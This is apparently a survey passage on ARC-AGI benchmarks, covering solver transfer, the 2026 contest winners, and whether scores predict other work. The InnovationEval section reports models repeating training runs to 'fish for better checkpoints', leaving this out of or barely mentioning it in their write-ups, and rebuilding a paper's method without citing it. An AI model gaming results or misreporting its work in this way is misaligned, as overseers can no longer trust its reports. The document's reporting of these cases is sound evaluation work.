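Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a general language model could call on such networks as tools for narrow problems. This would make little sense for some of their tasks. For example, their network predicts the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die by fixed rules, with about 66% accuracy, but any current coding model can write a few lines of code that predict it perfectly. Such tools would make more sense for ARC-AGI, where nobody can write the rule down in advance.

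### Carrying over to a harder version

Specialised solvers have carried over poorly even from one generation of ARC-AGI to the next. Chollet and colleagues found that the system that won the 2024 contest scored 56.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2, although the format was identical. They treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and found that each lost between 23% and 77% of its score on the second. GPT-6.2 loses less than 3%, so the survey's conclusion that no system of any kind kept its level is no longer true. GPT-6.2, a general model, has some advantage over the 2024 winners in this comparison, because OpenAI built it long after the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were published, while the winners could not have prepared for them.

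Some developers have tried to adapt ARC solvers to other problems. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their search program without a neural network, to look for differential equations instead of grid rules. The new version rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements. It still searches for a short description that fits the data, but it is a separate program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that models each game as a program, and suggests that with small changes it could work in other simple, predictable environments. The developers had a preliminary version but had not yet tested it widely. They also left open whether their tools would work on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games or had been unintentionally tailored to the public ones.

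### Do ideas move into general models?

A solver that is only ever used on one benchmark could still contribute an idea to general models. ARC Prize (2025) expects the general ideas in refinement loops and harnesses to become part of commercial models, but it expects the best results on particular tasks to keep depending on specialist knowledge and on answer-checkers outside the model. Chain-of-thought reasoning, refinement and memory are the cases to test this prediction against.

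Chain of thought fits the prediction best. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and reasoning models such as o1 plainly use it. However, a prompt that asks for reasoning steps shares little engineering with the reinforcement learning used to train o1. Also, the best-known early study of such prompts, by Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, came from Google, so its researchers were outside OpenAI but worked for a company that was building large models itself.

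The causal link between refinement loops and better general models is only asserted. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the ARC-AGI-2 score of Poetiq's refinement loop without using a loop in the same month, December 2025, so OpenAI is unlikely to have had time to copy Poetiq's method. Later models scored far higher. Providers absorbing refinement loops would explain those scores, but so would longer reasoning or training on ARC-style puzzles. ARC Prize itself interprets a long chain of thought as a kind of refinement, which would mean that models were already using refinement when Poetiq built its loop.

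Memory features, by contrast, seem to have moved from general products to the benchmark. OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in its own products before it tried them on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize then added a testing setup that uses such features.

In the best-documented case, a solver built for one benchmark was moved to a general agent framework, not into a model. NVIDIA researchers had built DreamTeam, a system for ARC-AGI-3 in which six specialised agents share a simulation of the game. It needed 1,821 lines of instructions for the agents and a 4,690-line engine that checked the simulation against past moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes how one agent in a general framework replaced both with 50 lines of instructions. The agent uses a live Python session as the simulator, and the framework's ordinary memory replaces the notes that the six agents passed on.

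The simpler agent scored 50.2% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games in ARC Prize's setup. The case is well documented because the same group built both systems and lists which parts replaced which. This is also a weakness, because the group knew which parts DreamTeam needed and may have designed the framework to include them. The remaining 50 lines still contain a method for playing these games, including attaching a prediction to every batch of moves. The idea moved into reusable software, and the models' weights did not change.

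### Does practice on puzzles improve other reasoning?

Instead of building a solver, a developer can train a model on the puzzles themselves. Several groups tried this in 2025, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Reasoning Gym*, by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, provides more than 100 generators of such problems, including algebra, logic and games. It reports that training on some kinds of problems improves performance on others, including standard mathematics tests.

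*Enigmata*, by Chen, He and colleagues, covers 36 kinds of puzzle. After training on them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved somewhat in mathematics and scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1, but it scored only 0.6% on ARC-AGI-2, well within what Chollet and colleagues regard as noise. Adding the puzzles to the training of a much larger ByteDance model also improved its results on contest mathematics and advanced science questions. The puzzles apparently helped more with some distant subjects than with a harder version of a closely related puzzle.

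In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved on visual mathematics problems, although the game training included no equations or diagrams, and it kept its general ability to interpret images.

Training on Snake may improve geometry by strengthening habits the model already has, such as checking a position before answering, since the game probably doesn't teach geometry itself. If so, other problems with checkable answers might work as well as games. The fairest control is to give a copy of the same model the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, then test both models on subjects that neither kind of training covered. A comparison with the untrained model can show that the practice helped, but not that games or puzzles work better than other problems.

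These gains also differ in kind from any transfer the HRM or the TRM has achieved. The models that improved began with broad knowledge of language and mathematics, and the puzzles improved how they used it. The HRM and the TRM start from random values, so they have no such knowledge to draw on.

### Three entries from Tufa Labs

Tufa Labs, an AI research group, changed its approach to the interactive games in little more than a year. In the summer of 2025, it entered ARC Prize's trial contest, which used three public and three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the contest drew 12 entries, and ARC Prize ran eight of them on the hidden games.

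Tufa Labs won with StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network that learned by trial and error. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and favoured those, without trying to work out the goal. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded. StochasticGoose scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, using 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per completed level. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the positions it had reached and pruned moves that led nowhere. It completed 13 levels this way and scored 6.71%.

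Both entries took advantage of a weakness in some preview games, which could be solved by searching for long enough. ARC Prize tried to remove this weakness from the later games.

By the end of June 2026, Tufa Labs had a completely different system, called The Duck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes this system, which won the contest's first interim prize. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a language model that anyone can download, and lets the model play by writing and running Python, much like the harness from Duke University. The model can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on one region. When the model's history grows too long, the system drops the oldest messages.

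Tufa Labs reported that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to the use of images and to better base models. Similarly, the highest-scoring run of forge, the third-placed entry, did not use the two components its developer had built, one to propose several moves and one to choose between them. But the runner-up, Reki, kept some hard-coded rules that made it favour clicking on small, unusually coloured shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped it from clicking on things that never responded.

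ARC Prize calls The Duck a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose. Tufa Labs built both for the same problem, but they share hardly any components. Experience with StochasticGoose may have helped the team, but its network, which had learned to click, had no obvious use in The Duck, which writes programs.

According to Faisal, Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That is almost six times the preview score, but the two are not directly comparable because the preview had only three hidden games and used provisional human baselines. In the 2026 contests, Tufa Labs also came second on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the winner of that contest came second on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The two teams' strengths were therefore not tied to one format.

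### The winners of 2026

ARC Prize released the contest results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first grand prize awarded for ARC-AGI. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

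The winning systems could not call a commercial model, but they scored not far behind commercial models. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs scored 72.56%. In the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. This comparison favours the contest entry, because entrants can give their models code and files, which are not available in the Standard harness. The contest also used different hidden games. With the Provider Adapter, Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%.

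Frieder's system is the clearest example of what a leading entry now contains. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It runs a general model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. On the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests a guess with a short batch of moves. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed or rejected and which scripts are worth reusing, so that the agent still has this information when its working memory fills up.

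The system's weights do not change while it plays a hidden game, so it learns only through the text that the model reads and the files that it writes. This differs sharply from StochasticGoose and from the 2025 winner on the fixed puzzles. That winner trained a separate adapter for every puzzle.

Much of the remaining work was getting a model of 176 billion parameters to run many sessions at once on the contest's hardware. Frieder compressed the model and moved part of its record of earlier text from the graphics card to the computer's main memory. The system also preserves each session while a program runs, so the model needn't process the whole history again afterwards. To produce text faster, a small helper model trained on the agents' own records predicts the next few words, and the large model checks them. Each of these measures allows the model more attempts or longer reasoning within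 the time limit, but doesn't make it better at finding a rule.

### What is still specialised?

In the title, Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and attributes the score to many design, training and running choices together. A rough comparison suggests how much these choices add up to. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* got 56.7% on ARC-AGI-2 with the same open model, a tool for testing the model's programs, and the same hardware limits. Frieder got 30 points more. Since both used the same base model, the difference must come from the engineering, the additional training, or both.

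The effect of the training is hard to isolate. Frieder recorded the agents' work in the contest software and used the records for distillation, in which a compressed model learns to imitate the original, and for reinforcement learning. One of the selected entries in each contest used weights from the reinforcement learning. The system loaded them at the start on ARC-AGI-2 and switched to them after six of the nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. Running the same software with the original weights would help to measure the training's effect, but the original model is too large for the contest's hardware.

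The base model may already be partly specialised for the benchmark. If Alibaba trained Qwen on ARC-style puzzles, as other companies appear to have done with their models, contest entrants who build on Qwen can benefit from that training without knowing about it.

Solvers not built on a general model have also improved. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above the winning score on the private puzzles in 2025, but more than 50 points below Frieder's system on the same leaderboard. Starting from a general model is now clearly the better way to get the highest score, but the small network is more informative for studying how much a system can learn from very little data.

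Frieder's methods for running a large model on modest hardware should be useful well beyond ARC, since they contain nothing specific to grids or games. But the compressed model lacks some of the original's "experts", the sub-networks that such a model divides its work between, and it has been trained on records from the contest, so it may have kept the abilities the puzzles require and lost others. Testing the model on ordinary programming tasks before and after compression would be a simple way to check.

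## Do high scores predict ability on other work?

For an ARC score to matter outside the contests, it has to predict how a system will do on other unfamiliar work. Psychologists call this predictive validity. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with high marks tend to get high grades later. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 0 if marks and grades are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The averages don't have to match, so an exam on which everyone gets over 90% can still have some predictive validity even if most of those students later fail half their courses.

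### Did ARC-AGI signal reasoning models and coding agents?

In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" in late 2024 when AI went beyond memorisation. A year later, the ARC Prize home page also credited the benchmark with identifying the rise of capable agents. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports Mike Knoop's view that ARC-AGI exposes gaps in ability before it becomes economically useful to close them. On this account, reasoning models beat ARC-AGI-1, and the coding agents of November and December 2025 beat ARC-AGI-2.

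ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped at about the same time as progress sped up across many benchmarks. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, three months before o3's result. Epoch AI finds a change of pace from the same month in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The change was therefore visible on other measures too, and customers could already use reasoning models before o3's ARC-AGI-1 result. But a change in the index's slope takes months of later results to see, while the jump on ARC-AGI-1 from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% was obvious at once. Fortune (2024) quotes ARC Prize's statement at the time that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

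The case for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. In December 2025, the best score was about 54%, and models did not reach 84% until early 2026. ARC Prize wrote in December that people were using the benchmark to demonstrate refinement loops, and coding agents became the explanation only later. AI companies release something notable every few months, so anyone looking back at a benchmark that took a year to solve can nearly always find an advance that coincided with it.

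TBPN Digest also makes a more testable forecast, that success on ARC-AGI-3 will probably signal that agents can work effectively in open-ended domains they have not seen. Low scores have already failed to predict poor performance on other work. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the benchmark's games although it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

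### One general ability or several

ARC scores might predict ability on other work simply because some models are better than others at nearly everything. From June to November 2026, ARC Prize listed 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The models rank in a similar order on the two tests (rank correlation 0.89).

Despite the correlation, models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%. Part of the gap comes from the setup, because Argon's 97.5% was with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 49.8%, which is still more than six times GPT-5.6's result.

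Whether ARC scores track general capability also depends on which index is used to measure capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The first pair also scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 93.3% and 95.0%, than the second, at 91.3% and 90.0%. But OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-2 scores and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index scores for five models, and the two with the highest ARC-AGI-2 scores have the lowest index scores.

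These samples are too small, and the models in them too similar, to show whether high scores predict ability on other work. Similarity among the models can hide a relationship, just as height helps in basketball but is a poor guide to who scores most among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

Suppose larger samples showed a strong common factor, so that one number for general capability explained most differences between models. Suppose also that this number correlated 0.9 with ARC scores and 0.8 with success at freelance work. If nothing else connected the two, ARC scores would correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with freelance success, and an employer who already knew a model's general capability would learn nothing more about its freelance work from its ARC score. A correlation well above 0.72 would be evidence that ARC measures something besides general capability that the work requires.

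A strong common factor might consist largely of the ability to adapt, so finding one would not show that this ability is unreal. Alternatively, the factor might arise because newer models have had more data, more computation and better training, which improve every score, much as children's vocabulary and shoe size both increase with age. Comparing models of the same age and size would help to separate these explanations.

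### ARC-AGI-3 and other tests of agents

Three models in OpenAI's announcement also have ARC-AGI-3 scores from the official Standard harness, or the version of it in use at the time. The table compares these with the other scores OpenAI lists.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 30.0% | 64.6% |
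| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | 55.9% | 12.5% | 88.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

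On the five tests directly below ARC-AGI-3, where an agent works through tasks on a computer, the three models rank in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3. On mathematics and reverse engineering, Opus 5 comes last. The matching order is weak evidence that ARC-AGI-3 predicts how well agents do other computer work, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The five tests also require overlapping skills, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The gaps between models vary widely, with Astra beating Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 and by 1.4 points on DeepSWE.

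Results from Artificial Analysis (2026) are less encouraging. On the company's own version of AutomationBench, Astra led with 69%, but xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67% despite getting only 2.1% on ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored 60%, more than three times its result in OpenAI's table, so implementation matters here as much as it does in the games. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead of Sol. By the usual formula, that means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, which is a solid improvement but much smaller than the change in the games.

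### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* from Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

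Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a Provider Adapter. The gap between 97.7% and 41.3% doesn't prove that the games exaggerate a model's ability, because the two scores use different standards. A full score in the games requires matching ordinary people who had never played them, while a freelance project counts only if it matches the work of a trained professional. Most of ARC Prize's human testers would probably fail most of the projects too, because they lack the skills, not because they are slow to adapt.

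With the adapter, Astra did slightly better than Fable 5.2 in the games, yet it succeeded on only about half as many projects. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and Astra 62.7%, which matches their order on the projects. Two models are too few to establish which setup better predicts success on projects, but the comparison is worth repeating with more.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They held the models to the standards they expect of colleagues. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% of the marks, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier trial in February. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a lot of repair, so the score doesn't show that an employer could hand over 65% of the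 work.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models' benchmark scores are higher than their usefulness at work would suggest. Designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers sometimes also train models for the benchmark. All of these reasons apply to ARC-AGI to some degree, although its designers did calibrate it on people.

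Tests may not separate the best models for long. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Inventing a training method

Freelance and office tasks mostly require known skills, while InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, requires something closer to a new idea. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the researchers chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-card time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The score was the new method's improvement over the existing one, as a share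 of SDPO's improvement.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times the legitimate part of the gain fell to 15%. The part that worked seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good result by luck more likely. Fable 5 described the extra runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own extra runs out of its write-up entirely.

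The training data of two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

Nobody could have predicted these failures from the ARC-AGI-2 scores of Sol (92.5%) and Fable 5 (89.2%). InnovationEval is less informative about whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict ability on other work, because Sol had done badly in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Astra, which solved them, could no longer take the test without prior knowledge. The human standard is also demanding, because Epoch AI compared the models with a successful project. A research team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might well have failed too. InnovationEval has so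 far used only this one paper.

Other experiments give a mixed picture of how inventive the models are:

- The company Prime Intellect had agents run their own machine-learning research without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method.
- *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

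AI can greatly speed up research without inventing methods on its own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. METR's report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

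### Reactions to Astra's score

OpenAI described ARC-AGI-3 as "saturated" and grouped it with benchmarks in mathematics and cybersecurity on which Astra also scored close to 100%. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who wrote that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and improved in how efficiently it learns. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

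Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, accepted that the advance was probably genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was especially pleased that the model wrote symbolic descriptions of the games, since he had argued for years that AI needs them. But he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

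Marcus called his remarks very tentative, but the Remote Labor Index supports his expectation for Astra, which fell short of professional quality on nearly four-fifths of the projects. Fable 5.2 roughly doubled Astra's result on the same index two months later, so such a judgement can quickly become outdated.

ARC Prize took a position between the two. It called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its view, each generation of the benchmark measures a "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and other gaps remain after one is closed.

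### Could anything refute the "residual gap" view?

ARC Prize had already given this caveat when it launched ARC-AGI-3, warning that solving the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The caveat is sound, because a few dozen games cannot show that a system can learn every human skill. Failure at something ordinary people learn easily is better evidence that a system is not AGI, though Sol's low score shows that the harness can also cause a failure.

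Some predictions made alongside this view have failed, including ARC Prize's expectation that machines would keep needing more actions than people. Chollet says he had expected a frontier model to take about a year to solve ARC-AGI-3, depending on how much developers targeted it, but it took less than six months. Neither failure is evidence against the central claim that a gap remains, and no score on an existing benchmark could be.

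It would count against the claim if designers kept looking for tasks that people learn quickly and AI does not, but could no longer find any. At present, they could always reply that they need more time or imagination. They can also choose tasks because current models fail at them, and will then nearly always find a gap, however small.

A stricter trial would fix its terms in advance. Suppose ARC Prize asked people with no access to the models to design 200 new kinds of task, and kept every task that most testers could learn within an hour. Before testing a model that was already on sale, it would announce that failing no more than 2% of the tasks counts as no meaningful gap. A model that passed would refute the claim for tasks that people can learn within an hour. Skills that take people years to acquire would need a much longer and more expensive trial.

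### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention of new ideas

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just applications of known ones. Case and Danger describe its theme as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Faisal's report gives no format, scoring rule or human baseline.

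Tasks that ask for an idea no one has had will be harder to score than grid puzzles, which have one correct answer, or games, which have a winning condition, because nobody can store the right answer in advance. InnovationEval avoids this problem by measuring how much an idea helps, whatever the idea is. However, new models had probably learned its comparison method before Epoch AI finished writing up the results.

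The earlier generations of ARC-AGI also relied on tasks that members of the public could do in minutes. If few human testers can invent anything new in a 90-minute session, a model's failure to do the same will not reveal a gap between AI and ordinary people. Inventions small enough for most testers to make may be hard to distinguish from new combinations of familiar parts, which the existing puzzles already require.

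Recent mathematical proofs make it harder to define what ARC-AGI-4 should test. According to Faisal, ARC Prize cites OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as signs that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. ARC Prize attributes these proofs to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration. But the Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so its 2026 proof presumably contains ideas that nobody had written down. ARC-AGI-4's designers will have to specify what a system must invent beyond such ideas, perhaps by asking it to find the problem as well as the solution.
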